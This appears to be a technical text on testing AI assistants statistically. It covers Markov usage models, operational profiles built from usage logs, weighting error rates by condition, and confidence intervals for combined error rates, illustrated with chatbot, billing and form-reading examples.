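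Testers can calculate several useful quantities from the chain before running any tests. To find the expected number of visits to a state in one session, they take each state that can lead to it, multiply that state's expected visits by the probability of moving from it to the state in question, and add the results. This gives one linear equation per state, and the solutions add up to the expected length of a session. In the menu example, the expected length is 20.1 inputs, with a standard deviation of 15.8. At five seconds per input, a typical test takes about 105 seconds. Whittaker and Thomason estimate that testers need 12 sessions (21 minutes) to reach every state and 36 sessions (63 minutes) to use every transition. In two series of sessions they generated, the last unused transition appeared at session 40 and session 26.

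The chain also gives the long-run share of steps spent in each state. If the end of each session leads straight to the start of the next, this share settles to a fixed value, the state's *stationary probability*. These probabilities are the weights in an operational profile of single steps, so the usage model contains that profile along with the order in which operations occur.

To generate a test, a program starts at the first state and picks transitions at random, according to their probabilities, until it reaches the end. Because the menu chain contains loops, it can produce an unlimited number of different sessions.

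### An assistant that answers follow-up questions

The same calculations work for a chatbot. Suppose every session opens with a question. The user then asks a follow-up with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves. After each follow-up, the user asks another with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves. The assistant fails on 1% of opening turns and 5% of follow-ups.

Let f be the expected number of follow-ups in a session. A follow-up comes either after the opening turn, with probability 0.4, or after another follow-up, with probability 0.5, so

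f = 0.4 + 0.5f

which gives f = 0.8. The average session therefore has 1.8 turns, of which opening turns make up 56% and follow-ups 44%. The failure rate per turn is

(1 × 1% + 0.8 × 5%) ÷ 1.8 = 2.8%

To find the share of sessions with a failure, let s be the probability that the assistant makes no mistake from a follow-up until the end of the session. It must get that follow-up right, and then the user either leaves or asks another:

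s = 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5s)

This gives s = 0.905. The probability that a whole session has no failures is then 0.99 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.905) = 0.952, so 4.8% of sessions contain at least one failure.

The same assistant with the same users thus has an error rate of 2.8% per turn or 4.8% per session, so an error rate is ambiguous without its unit of exposure. If the 2.8% were quoted without its unit, a rival that fails in 4% of sessions would look worse than this assistant, even though it fails in a smaller share of sessions.

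The two rates also respond differently to changes in use. Suppose users start asking more follow-ups, so each one leads to another with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5.

| | Another follow-up with probability 0.5 | Another follow-up with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected turns per session | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Follow-ups as a share of turns | 44% | 67% |
| Failure rate per turn | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Sessions with at least one failure | 4.8% | 9.3% |

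The assistant has not changed, but its failure rate rises by about a third per turn and nearly doubles per session. Someone who pays staff to check each reply needs the rate per turn, while someone who wants to know how many customers will get at least one wrong answer needs the rate per session. Converting one rate into the other requires the usage model, because the average session length doesn't show how failures are spread across sessions.

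### Recording failures in a second chain

Whittaker and Thomason record what happens during testing in a separate *testing chain*. It starts as a copy of the usage chain with a count of zero on every transition. Each time a test session passes through a transition, that transition's count increases by one. Dividing each count by the total for all transitions leaving the same state gives the observed probabilities.

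When the software fails, the testers add a state for that failure at the point in the session where it occurred. If the failure ends the session, the new state leads to the end state. Otherwise, it leads to the state that the session reached next. After a repair, the testers reset the counts, but to track development they can also keep a copy that they never reset.

The testing chain gives two measures of reliability, the probability that a session ends without passing through a failure state and the average number of steps between failures. Suppose testers run 1,000 sessions with the chatbot and find 10 failures on the 1,000 opening turns and 40 on 800 follow-ups. Failures then occur once every 36 turns on average. If the transition counts match the usage model, the calculation above gives a 95.2% chance of a session without failure.

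Testers can check that figure by counting the sessions that contained a failure, which should be about 48 of the 1,000. This count doesn't depend on the Markov assumption, so a large gap between the two numbers suggests that the chain doesn't accurately model how failures cluster. Both numbers rely on Whittaker and Thomason's assumption of a perfect oracle, meaning a way to judge correctly whether each output is a failure. This is much harder to arrange for a chatbot's replies than for a menu.

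### Deciding when to stop

Tests should continue at least until the sessions so far are representative of the usage model. To measure this, Whittaker and Thomason calculate the *discriminant* between the usage chain U and the testing chain T:

D(U, T) = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̂ᵢⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the long-run share of state i in the usage chain, pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from i to j, and p̂ᵢⱼ is the corresponding share observed in testing. The discriminant is zero only when every p̂ᵢⱼ equals pᵢⱼ. Testers cannot calculate it until they have used every transition at least once, since otherwise some p̂ᵢⱼ would be zero.

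Suppose in the first 100 test sessions with the chatbot, 66 users leave after the opening turn instead of the expected 60. The other 34 ask 64 follow-ups in total, 30 of which lead to another. If nothing fails, the discriminant is 0.0075. Later sessions will usually bring it closer to zero, though a run of unusual sessions can push it up for a while. In one of Whittaker and Thomason's series, a failure-free test briefly had a higher value than a test with three failures. They advise watching the trend and stopping when the value has stayed below a chosen threshold for some time with little change.

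A failure raises the discriminant because it takes some of the observed probability away from the normal transitions. Testers then need many more failure-free sessions to bring the discriminant back down, so the rule requires more testing of software that has failed.

The rule suits software that developers can repair until failures stop. A language model normally keeps failing at some rate, so its discriminant never reaches zero. For the chatbot above, with failure rates of 1% and 5%, the discriminant would level off at about 0.04. Testers using a threshold of 0.01 would therefore never stop, while those using 0.05 could stop even though the failure rate had not changed.

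A low discriminant is also weak evidence of reliability when testing has been short. After 100 sessions without a failure, the discriminant could easily be below 0.01, but a chatbot that fails in 3% of sessions has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. Testers of AI systems should use the discriminant to check that their sample resembles expected use, and choose the number of sessions based on how precisely they need to estimate the error rate. Whittaker and Thomason offered the testing chain as a supplement to existing reliability models.

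### Does the next step depend only on the current state?

The chatbot's usage model gives each follow-up the same chance of leading to another, whether it is the user's first or fifth. Testers can check this assumption against session records. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users ask a first follow-up, 160 of those (40%) ask a second, and 96 of those (60%) ask a third. If the true probability were the same at both points, a gap this large, more than four standard errors, would be very unlikely. The average session length would not reveal the problem, because it would still be 1.8 turns if 60% of users continued at every later point too.

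The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state. Whittaker and Thomason's menu example already does this by recording whether a project has been selected, which changes what happens next. The chatbot's model could separate first follow-ups from later ones. But each added fact multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer observations for estimating each probability. Whittaker and Thomason suggest shrinking large models by describing inputs more abstractly, for example by replacing a series of arrow keys with "choose Print Report".

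The assumption is harder to justify for conversational AI, because the system's own output influences the next step. Mills noted that realistic tests must account for the outputs users have already seen and what they need as a result. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot is more likely to ask again, and the wrong answer stays in the conversation, where it may cause further errors.

Suppose that users continue with probability 0.9 after any failed reply, that the assistant fails on 40% of turns that follow a failure, and that everything else stays the same. The share of sessions with at least one failure is still 4.8%, because nothing changes until the first failure. But the failure rate per turn rises from 2.8% to 4.2%, and sessions with a failure now contain 1.6 failures on average instead of 1.05. Estimating the new rates requires a model with separate states for turns after a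 success and turns after a failure.

This also limits how testers can generate sessions. In the menu program, they can write every key press in advance, since a key press makes sense whatever the program displayed. A user's reply to a chatbot often makes sense only as a response to a particular answer. If testers replay recorded conversations with a new model, the user's later messages respond to things the new model never wrote. Testers could have people continue each conversation, which is slow, or use another language model to play the user, which is faster, but the simulated user may not behave like a real one.

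### Looking for hidden states in language models

Some of the relevant history may be impossible to observe. For example, a long conversation might gradually confuse a model without any single turn marking the change. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a *hidden Markov model* for this problem. It assumes that the conversation is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own success rate for each type of task. From one task to the next, the conversation stays in the same state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The analyst infers the states from runs of successes and failures.

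The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each answer reading-comprehension questions from two benchmarks in one continuous conversation and programming problems from two other benchmarks in a second, so earlier questions and answers stayed in context. To choose the number of hidden states, the team fitted the hidden-state model to the first 70% of each conversation and checked how well it predicted the rest.

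A model with one state, which treats outcomes as independent, predicted best for Claude's programming and GPT-5.2's reading. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues chose three states for the other two conversations. In Claude's reading conversation, the states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and the chance of staying in the same state from one task to the next was between 94% and 98%. Taken at face value, this means Claude had long stretches of good and bad performance. The three-state model's 95% interval for Claude's reading reliability was 0.22 wide, much wider than the interval from a model that treats outcomes as independent. They conclude that ignoring dependence between outcomes may lead to overconfident claims.

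The evidence for dependence in the real conversations is thin. The held-out results were only about 1.2 times as likely under three states as under one for Claude's reading, and 1.3 times as likely for GPT-5.2's programming. The team also fully shuffled the order of Claude's results, which should break up any good and bad spells, and refitted the three-state model. The interval was 0.228 wide after the shuffle, compared with 0.218 before. On artificial data with independent outcomes, the three-state model gave an interval 0.146 wide, while the independent model gave 0.026. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from fitting more states, whether or not the order of tasks matters.

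The method did work on artificial data with strong dependence built in. When the chance of staying in the same state was 90%, the hidden Markov model predicted later outcomes much better than the independent model and estimated reliability more accurately. It could be useful for real conversations if they turn out to have dependence that strong. But the study had only one conversation for each combination of model and subject, so it can't show how much reliability varies between conversations. Running many separate conversations would help, as would a comparison in which each task starts a new conversation.

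Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe their experiment as a proof of concept and warn against treating it as direct evidence of how context affects reliability in real use. Their benchmark tasks came in a fixed order, however well the model did. In practice, a programmer who asks an assistant for code often asks it to fix that code next. An operational profile with 70% of requests for new code and 30% for debugging leaves out the fact that one often leads to the other. If debugging is harder than writing new code, and harder still after a bad first attempt, the overall error rate calculated from those weights could be too low.

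## Choosing the conditions for an AI system and finding how often each occurs

An analyst can list the operations of a call-forwarding service or a menu program because the set is fixed. An AI assistant accepts any text, so the assessor has to define the conditions. The assessor should first write down exactly what the error rate will describe.

### Specifying the claim

Zhao's example of a billing assistant shows how specific a claim needs to be. The assistant reads a limited summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents. It can recommend handing the case to a person, but it cannot change the account. The company will accept one version of this service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation with one of its own customers is below 2.5%. The threshold is hypothetical, but every part of the claim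 affects the result.

The claim covers the company's own customers because the same underlying model may write code or fiction for other people, whose requests are not evidence about billing disputes. It covers one version of the service, which includes the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the text generation settings, the search over policy documents, the filters, the permissions and the rules that route requests to one model or another. Zhao gives the scoring rubric and the judge separate version numbers because a stricter judge raises the measured error rate even when the service has not changed.

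The claim must also include a rule for scoring each way a conversation can end. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 900 adequate answers, 60 handovers to a person and 40 abandoned chats. The failure rate is 4% if only abandoned chats count as failures, and 10% if handovers count too. Abandoned chats are the hardest to score, because a customer who leaves may have given up or may have found the answer.

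A serious failure in Zhao's rubric has a severity of 3 or higher, which excludes an awkward sentence. Serious failures include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information, and telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it isn't.

Zhao then supposes that testing gives an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. The company would not accept the service on this evidence, even though the estimate is below 2.5% and the true rate may be too. The assessment record also includes a review date and lists the changes that would require earlier reassessment. Zhao presents this as a research proposal, and nobody has yet shown that independent assessors working from the same specification would build equivalent tests.

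### Four requirements for a set of conditions

The conditions should divide up the demands that the claim covers so that each demand falls under exactly one condition. An assessor should be able to recognise each condition from the input alone. The error rate should be fairly uniform within each condition, and there should be few enough conditions to measure.

"Input" here means everything that exists before the system answers, including the customer's account summary. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used conditions that cannot be identified from the input. They tested an AI pipeline that takes a chemical substance and returns the codes for the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. They divided the substances into those with one hazard code and those with two or more. The division is a sensible guide to difficulty,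 since none of their three models failed on a single-code substance and two failed on some of the others. But the number of codes is part of the correct answer, so a company with a log of 10,000 requests could not count how many belong to each condition without looking up the right answer to every one.

Sorting the log by the model's own answers would not solve the problem, because every failure by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, left out a code. A two-code substance with one code missing would look like a single-code substance, and the failure would be counted in the easy condition. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that a real log would need to be sorted by a feature visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. They set their profile at 20% single-code and 80% multiple-code substances without estimating it from usage. A billing assistant has a similar problem. Identifying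 "disputes in which the customer is right" requires an investigation, whereas "disputes about a duplicate charge" are usually clear from the first message.

To cover every demand without overlap, a set of conditions needs one for whatever is left over and a rule for demands that fit two. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and academic economists, sort messages into 24 categories that include "other" and "unclear". If a conversation contains several requests, they choose the category most relevant to the last message. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a separate study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, use the same 24 categories but label each conversation from its first five exchanges. A customer who starts with a duplicate charge and ends by asking how to cancel could get a different label under each rule. Either rule works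 if the assessor applies it to both the log and the tests.

The error rate within a condition doesn't have to be uniform if testers draw that condition's demands at random from real use. The weighted average is then correct however much the error rate varies inside the condition. When testers choose the cases themselves, the result can depend on their choices. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on 30 of 70 runs in the multiple-code condition, or 43%. Each of the seven substances had ten runs, and the model failed all ten on three substances and none on the other four. The 43% therefore depends entirely on which seven substances the team picked. If a tenth of real requests in that condition were like those for the three failing substances, and the rest were like those for the other four, the true rate would be 10%.

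To make conditions more uniform, assessors should define them by features that predict difficulty. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest the type of task, the difficulty of the input and the availability of evidence. For the billing assistant, Zhao suggests the kind of billing problem, the language, the customer's circumstances and what the document search can find.

Five kinds of problem, four languages and three levels of available evidence make 60 conditions. Testing each one 50 times means judging 3,000 conversations, and the estimates are still rough. If a condition's true error rate is 5%, the estimate from 50 tests has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Assessors can merge conditions that have similar error rates, because their relative weights hardly affect the overall error rate.

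In a simulation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, using the wrong profile made little difference. They generated artificial test results for a system with a known success rate of 58.6%, then estimated that rate using weights copied from the sizes of the test datasets. A simple statistical model gave 57.3% with the copied weights and 57.8% with the true ones. With ten times as much data, the copied weights happened to give the slightly better estimate. The profile still matters, since the weights made a large difference in the earlier GPT-4o example.

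The right level of detail also depends on who will use the result. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues prescribe no standard set of conditions. They note that a vendor may want a figure across all uses, while a programmer may care only about coding and a Python developer only about Python.

### Counting from logs

The best source of weights is the log of a service already in use. The assessor draws conversations at random, assigns each to a condition and counts how many fall under each one. If 30 of 1,000 conversations are Spanish-language disputes, the estimated weight of that condition is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 2.1% to 4.3%.

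The sample has to cover the whole cycle of use. Anthropic's June 2026 report for the Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. Tax questions on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Earlier reports in the series used seven-day samples. The sample for *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) ran from 5 to 12 February, so it would have missed the tax rush. A billing assistant probably has its own peak when invoices go out, so its assessor should sample at least one full billing period.

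Having people read the conversations is slow and intrudes on users' privacy, so AI companies have language models label them. Anthropic's system, Clio, groups conversations into thousands of topics that it finds in the data, which can reveal uses that nobody anticipated. The Economic Index grew out of this work. Chatterji and colleagues use a fixed list of categories, which makes it easier to compare one month with the next. Their software removes personal information, and the researchers see only the labels. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigns each message to a category after reading up to ten earlier messages.

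Automatic labels contain mistakes. Chatterji and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of three people on 149 public messages, using kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. For broad topics, kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.56. The people agreed with one another even less, at 0.47, so part of the problem is that the categories are vague. The model also erred in consistent directions, assigning too few messages to seeking information, technical help and self-expression, and too many to practical guidance.

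A small error in labelling can greatly distort the weight of a rare condition. Suppose 4% of conversations are disputes. The classifier catches 80% of them but also labels 3% of all other conversations as disputes. The measured share is

0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 3% = 6.1%

which is half as high again as the true share. If assessors check a sample by hand, they can estimate both error rates of the classifier and correct the result:

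w = (m − b) / (a − b)

Here m is the measured share, a is the proportion of real disputes that the classifier catches, and b is the proportion of other conversations that it wrongly counts as disputes. With these numbers, w is again 4%.

Testers can instead define the condition as "whatever the classifier labels a dispute". The weight is then correct by definition, and so is the error rate if testers draw their cases from the conversations with that label. This approach fails if testers write the cases themselves. Nearly half of the conversations labelled as disputes in this example are about something else, so tests made entirely of real disputes would measure a different condition from the one the classifier counted.

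### Published usage figures

An assessor without a log can look at what AI companies and researchers have published. The table gives the largest shares from three sources.

| Source | Users and period | What it counts | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT consumer accounts, mid-2025 | One message from each sampled conversation | Practical guidance 29%, writing 24%, seeking information 24%, multimedia 7%, technical help 5% |
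| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, December 2022 to February 2026 | Conversations | Practical guidance 28.8%, seeking information 22.0%, writing 21.5%, technical help 8.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude chat and Cowork (its product for longer office tasks), spring 2026 | Conversations, by main output | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |

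According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, multimedia use has reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages since the company released a new image generator in April 2026. OpenAI also regularly updates its *Signals individual data* (2026), a dataset that includes messages up to September 2026. The dataset leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

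Frequencies measured on one product can be badly wrong for another. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Anthropic study including only queries that might involve an occupational task. If a model failed on 12% of programming requests and 3% of all others, its overall error rate would be 3.4% with the ChatGPT share of programming requests and 6.0% with the Claude share.

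The published categories are also too broad to serve as conditions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the practical guidance category includes questions about both symptoms and religious practice. When they had software group each country's conversations without a fixed list of categories, they found uses that the standard categories hide, such as Urdu–English translation, the largest group in Pakistan at 7.2% of conversations.

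Very fine categories have the opposite problem, because testing only the most common ones can miss most of what people do. Anthropic's January 2026 report counted over 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up only 24% of the sampled conversations. By February the top ten's share had fallen to 19%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

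Published tables usually give the share of each feature separately, which raises the same problem as Juhlin's configurations. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian sample, 11% of conversations in which users requested a task were in a language other than English, compared with 31% of those in which users mainly expressed feelings or views. Multiplying the overall share of non-English conversations by the overall share of task requests would therefore give too much weight to non-English tasks.

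Published figures can still help a company check whether it has left out a type of use and draw up a rough first profile. Under Zhao's rule, a public dataset is only a proxy until someone establishes how it relates to the intended use.

### Counting messages, conversations or users

The same log can give three quite different profiles. Suppose a company has 100 customers. Ninety are individuals who each ask one simple question a month, in a conversation of two messages. The other ten are firms that each open 20 disputes a month, each in a conversation of six messages.

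| Counted by | Simple questions | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 90 (90%) | 10 (10%) |
| Conversations | 90 (31%) | 200 (69%) |
| Messages | 180 (13%) | 1,200 (87%) |

If the assistant fails in 1% of conversations about simple questions and 4% of disputes, its error rate per conversation is 3.1%. Weighting by users gives 1.3%, the average of the error rates that individual customers experience. That figure is reasonable for a company that cares equally about each customer, but it would give about four failures in 290 conversations, when the company should expect about nine. If the claim defines a demand as one conversation, each condition must be weighted by its share of conversations.

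Real usage is also concentrated among heavy users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants had an average of 162 conversations each, but the median was 60. The less active half of the users therefore contributed at most 19% of the conversations. The 530 participants who had at least 30 conversations over at least a year accounted for 42% of users and 78% of the conversations that the researchers classified.

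Published figures don't always count the unit their label names, so readers need to check. Chatterji and colleagues report shares of messages, but they sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A long conversation was no more likely to be selected than a short one, so the result is closer to a share of conversations. They adjusted the sample to match the total number of messages sent each day, but that doesn't restore the weight of long conversations within a day. For a separate analysis of about 130,000 users, they built one sample that represents users in proportion to the messages they send, and another with at most six messages per user.

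Counting by user can also hide conditions entirely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* assigned each user to the language that appears most often in their messages. Someone who writes 60% of their messages in English and 40% in Hindi counts as an English user, so the profile omits their Hindi messages.

Users' occupations are a poor guide to the tasks they use an AI system for. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data, 23% of respondents worked in management, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing.

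### Pilots, surveys and estimates for new products

A new product has no log, and the closest substitute is a pilot with real customers. Pilots are usually small, so rare conditions may not appear. A condition that makes up 0.5% of use has a 13% chance of being absent from a pilot of 400 conversations. Pilot volunteers may also be more confident with technology than later customers.

New users may also change how they use a product as they get used to it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 people's first three active months on ChatGPT with their last three, a median of 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which a user mainly expressed feelings or views rose by 13.7 percentage points. A billing assistant gives people less room to find new uses, so its profile may settle sooner, but after launch the company should still recount how often each condition occurs.

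Asking people what they do with AI is less reliable than observing them. Respondents to the survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reported much less software development, creative work and sexual role-play than studies of chat logs have found. Some of the gap may come from surveying a different group of people, but embarrassment could plausibly explain why few reported role-play. Counting what people write about AI online can instead overstate a use. Chatterji and colleagues mention a study of forum posts and articles that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, while their own classifier put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The difference is large even allowing for the self-expression that the classifier tends to miss.

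Public chat logs are another option. WildChat-4.8M contains conversations collected between April 2023 and July 2025 from people who let researchers record their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. It records each user's country, which *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses to select 37,845 conversations. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that people who choose an unusual interface tend to be more technical than the average user. Their own participants, who donated their complete ChatGPT histories, were gig workers on a paid-task website, and many were students. The researchers therefore present their figures as describing that group, not the four countries.

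Where no data exists, the assessor has to use expert estimates, as in Musa's method. The assessor should label them as assumptions, as Tunctürk and colleagues do with their 20/80 profile, and give each one a range to use later in the calculation. Customer-service staff who answer the phone are likely to know more about how common each type of dispute is than the engineers who build the assistant. Call records would be better, although people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a person.

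### Users and conditions that the counts miss

A log contains only the people who already use the service. It leaves out customers who phone because the assistant handles their language badly. If the company closes the phone line, these customers will have to use the assistant, in a language that had almost no weight in the profile. The log also leaves out requests that users have stopped making because the assistant kept failing on them.

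Published data leaves out more people. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, people using ChatGPT without an account, people who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and banned or deactivated accounts. They also excluded deleted conversations, and people probably deleted some of those because they were sensitive. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study misses people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine.

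Rare groups are hard to count even when they are present. In the part of the ChatGPT study that linked usage to jobs, the data partner did not release figures for groups of fewer than 100 users, so 99 anaesthesiologists would have been counted only within a larger category. Such privacy rules protect individuals, but they also hide small groups whose error rates may be unusual.

Even a company with its own log will have few labelled examples of rare conditions. A condition with a weight of 0.2% will appear about ten times in 5,000 labelled conversations, which gives a 95% interval for its weight of about 0.1% to 0.4%. This uncertainty often has little effect on the overall error rate, because even if the assistant failed in half of those conversations, they would add only 0.1 percentage points. It matters much more when the failures are severe, such as disclosing someone's account details.

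For small groups, Zhao suggests *partial pooling*, which pulls a group's estimate towards those of similar groups, more strongly when the group has less data. Assessors can also collect extra examples of rare but important conditions. They must record how they chose these examples, because the extra examples would otherwise inflate the conditions' weights.

Logs are a much better source of weights than of error rates. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to judge from users' next messages whether they were satisfied, and it agreed with human judges barely more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.14). Few users leave ratings, so the ratings are selective, and 86% of those in the study's sample were positive. The assessor therefore still has to test the system and judge its answers with a proper oracle.

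### The same request in different words

Zhao separates how often a demand occurs from how often users express it in each possible form, including its wording, formatting and language. The error rate for a demand d is then a weighted average of its own:

e(d) = k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ + … + kₘrₘ

where kⱼ is the share of users who express the demand in form j, and rⱼ is the probability that the system fails on that form. Suppose customers report a duplicate charge in three ways.

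| How the customer writes | Share | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences in English | 50% | 1% |
| A few words without punctuation | 35% | 3% |
| Spanish and English mixed | 15% | 12% |

The error rate for this demand is 0.5 × 1% + 0.35 × 3% + 0.15 × 12% = 3.35%. Testers who wrote every case in full English sentences would report 1%. Testers who used all three forms equally often would report 5.3%, which is the same kind of distortion as in the fax example.

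Tidy test questions probably don't represent what people type. Anthropic found that Claude's replies took, on average, about one more year of education to understand than the prompts did, and suggests this may be partly because prompts are often terse and informal. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that their language-detection software often misidentified Hindi and Urdu written in the Latin alphabet, and text that mixes languages. An assessor who relies on similar software may not notice that these conversations form a separate condition.

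How much prompt format affects accuracy depends on the model. The 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found across formats came from a 2023 model given prompts with worked examples. Zhao cautions that this result shows how much accuracy can vary, but not how often users encounter the bad formats. He also describes a 2024 study of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families by Zhou and colleagues, who found that models trained to follow instructions were more stable across different prompts. But those models also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, which human judges sometimes missed.

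Newer results show that outcomes can vary even when the input stays the same. In the chemical-hazard tests, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed on seven runs with the same page and succeeded on the others, although its temperature setting, which controls randomness, was zero. In other cases, repetition changes little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, 257 programming problems. It solved 47.1% on the first attempt, and 49.4% when they counted a problem as solved if any of three attempts passed. It failed all three attempts on most of the problems it failed at first, so in this test the choice of problem mattered much more than chance variation between answers.

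Zhao suggests finding out how users phrase a demand by looking at how people reword their own requests, collecting different expressions of the same request from the log, or asking people to write a request from a description. Having a language model generate paraphrases is easier, but someone has to check that real users would write them and that the acceptable answers stay the same. In one conversation that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe, a user listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Without the symptoms, the question would be similar but might have a different right answer, so the version with symptoms should count as a separate demand.

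The simplest way to get the right mixture of wordings is to test on real messages, drawn at random from the log within each condition and left as users wrote them. The sample then already reflects how often each wording occurs, and Zhao warns against adjusting for wording a second time. If privacy rules prevent this, testers can write cases that match the observed share of each kind of wording. Of every 100 cases for the duplicate-charge demand, 50 would be in full sentences, 35 in a few words and 15 in mixed Spanish and English.

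## Combining the error rates into one figure

An assessor who has a weight and an error rate for every condition can calculate the overall error rate, but a usable figure also needs an interval showing how far off it could be. For example, suppose a company uses a model to copy details from forms into a database. A demand is one page, and the model fails on a page if it gets any detail wrong. The company sorts pages into clean typed files, scans of printed pages, and anything with handwriting on it. It has counted how often each kind arrives and tested the model on 500 pages of each.

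| Condition | Weight | Failures in 500 tests | Error rate | Weight × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 80% | 5 | 1% | 0.80% |
| Scanned | 17% | 25 | 5% | 0.85% |
| Handwritten | 3% | 100 | 20% | 0.60% |
| All pages | 100% | | | 2.25% |

The overall error rate is 2.25%. The model failed on 130 of the 1,500 test pages, or 8.7%, which is also the plain average of the three error rates. That is nearly four times the overall rate, because it treats handwriting as a third of the company's work. The last column also shows that halving the error rate on handwriting would lower the overall rate by 0.3 percentage points, while halving it on typed pages would lower it by 0.4, even though the model already reads typed pages well.

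### The uncertainty of the weighted average

Another 500 typed pages might produce 3 failures or 8 instead of 5. If the true error rate is e, the result for one page (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) has a variance of e(1 − e), and the share of failures among n independent pages has a variance of e(1 − e)/n. Multiplying that share by a weight w multiplies its variance by w². Because the company tested different pages in each condition, the three variances add up, so

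standard error = √[w₁²e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + w₂²e₂(1 − e₂)/n₂ + w₃²e₃(1 − e₃)/n₃]

The numbers in the table give a standard error of 0.40 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 1.5% to 3.0%. The formula treats the weights as exact. If they were estimated from a sample of the log, the interval would be wider. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score so that readers can judge its precision.

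Typed pages account for 81% of the variance in the combined error rate, and handwritten pages for 2%. The handwriting error rate is the least certain of the three, with a standard error of 1.8 points against 0.4 for typed pages. But handwriting has a small weight, which reduces the effect of that uncertainty on the total to 0.05 points. Moving some of the tests from handwriting to typed pages would therefore narrow the interval for the combined rate.

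The usual interval is unreliable when there are few tests or few failures, and the typed pages produced only five failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the usual interval on artificial test results generated from known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that treats every rate as equally likely before testing. After f failures in n tests, the Bayesian method describes the error rate with a beta distribution with parameters 1 + f and 1 + n − f.

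The distribution of a weighted sum of such rates generally has no exact formula, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulate it. For the document reader, a program would draw an error rate for typed pages from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 496, one for scans with 26 and 476, and one for handwriting with 101 and 401. It would multiply each rate by its weight, add the results and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the totals runs from about 1.7% to 3.4%. The upper end is 0.4 percentage points higher than that of the usual interval, which could decide whether the model meets a requirement.

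### Conditions with no observed failures

Suppose a newer version of the model makes no mistakes on 50 handwritten pages. The estimated error rate is zero, so the variance formula also gives zero, as if the company were certain that the model never misreads handwriting. Bowyer and colleagues call the resulting interval "clearly not right". *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests language models on a sample of benign and illicit financial transactions, has the same problem. The formula gives zero variance for some groups of transactions, although the models' predictions could vary on transactions outside the sample, so the paper uses a separate, more conservative interval.

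The usual upper bound is the error rate at which 50 passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)⁵⁰ = 0.05

This gives e = 5.8%. Handwriting has a weight of 3%, so it could still add up to 0.17 points to the overall rate. With the same result, typed pages, which have a weight of 80%, could add up to 4.7 points. If the company tests no handwritten pages, it cannot rule out a 100% error rate on them, and they could add up to 3 points.

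Averaging such bounds across many conditions exaggerates the uncertainty, since the true rates are unlikely to all be at their limits at once. If the system passes all 50 tests in each of ten equally common conditions, each condition has a bound of 5.8%, and so does their weighted average. But together the company's tests are 500 passes on the right mixture of pages, which gives a bound of 0.6%.

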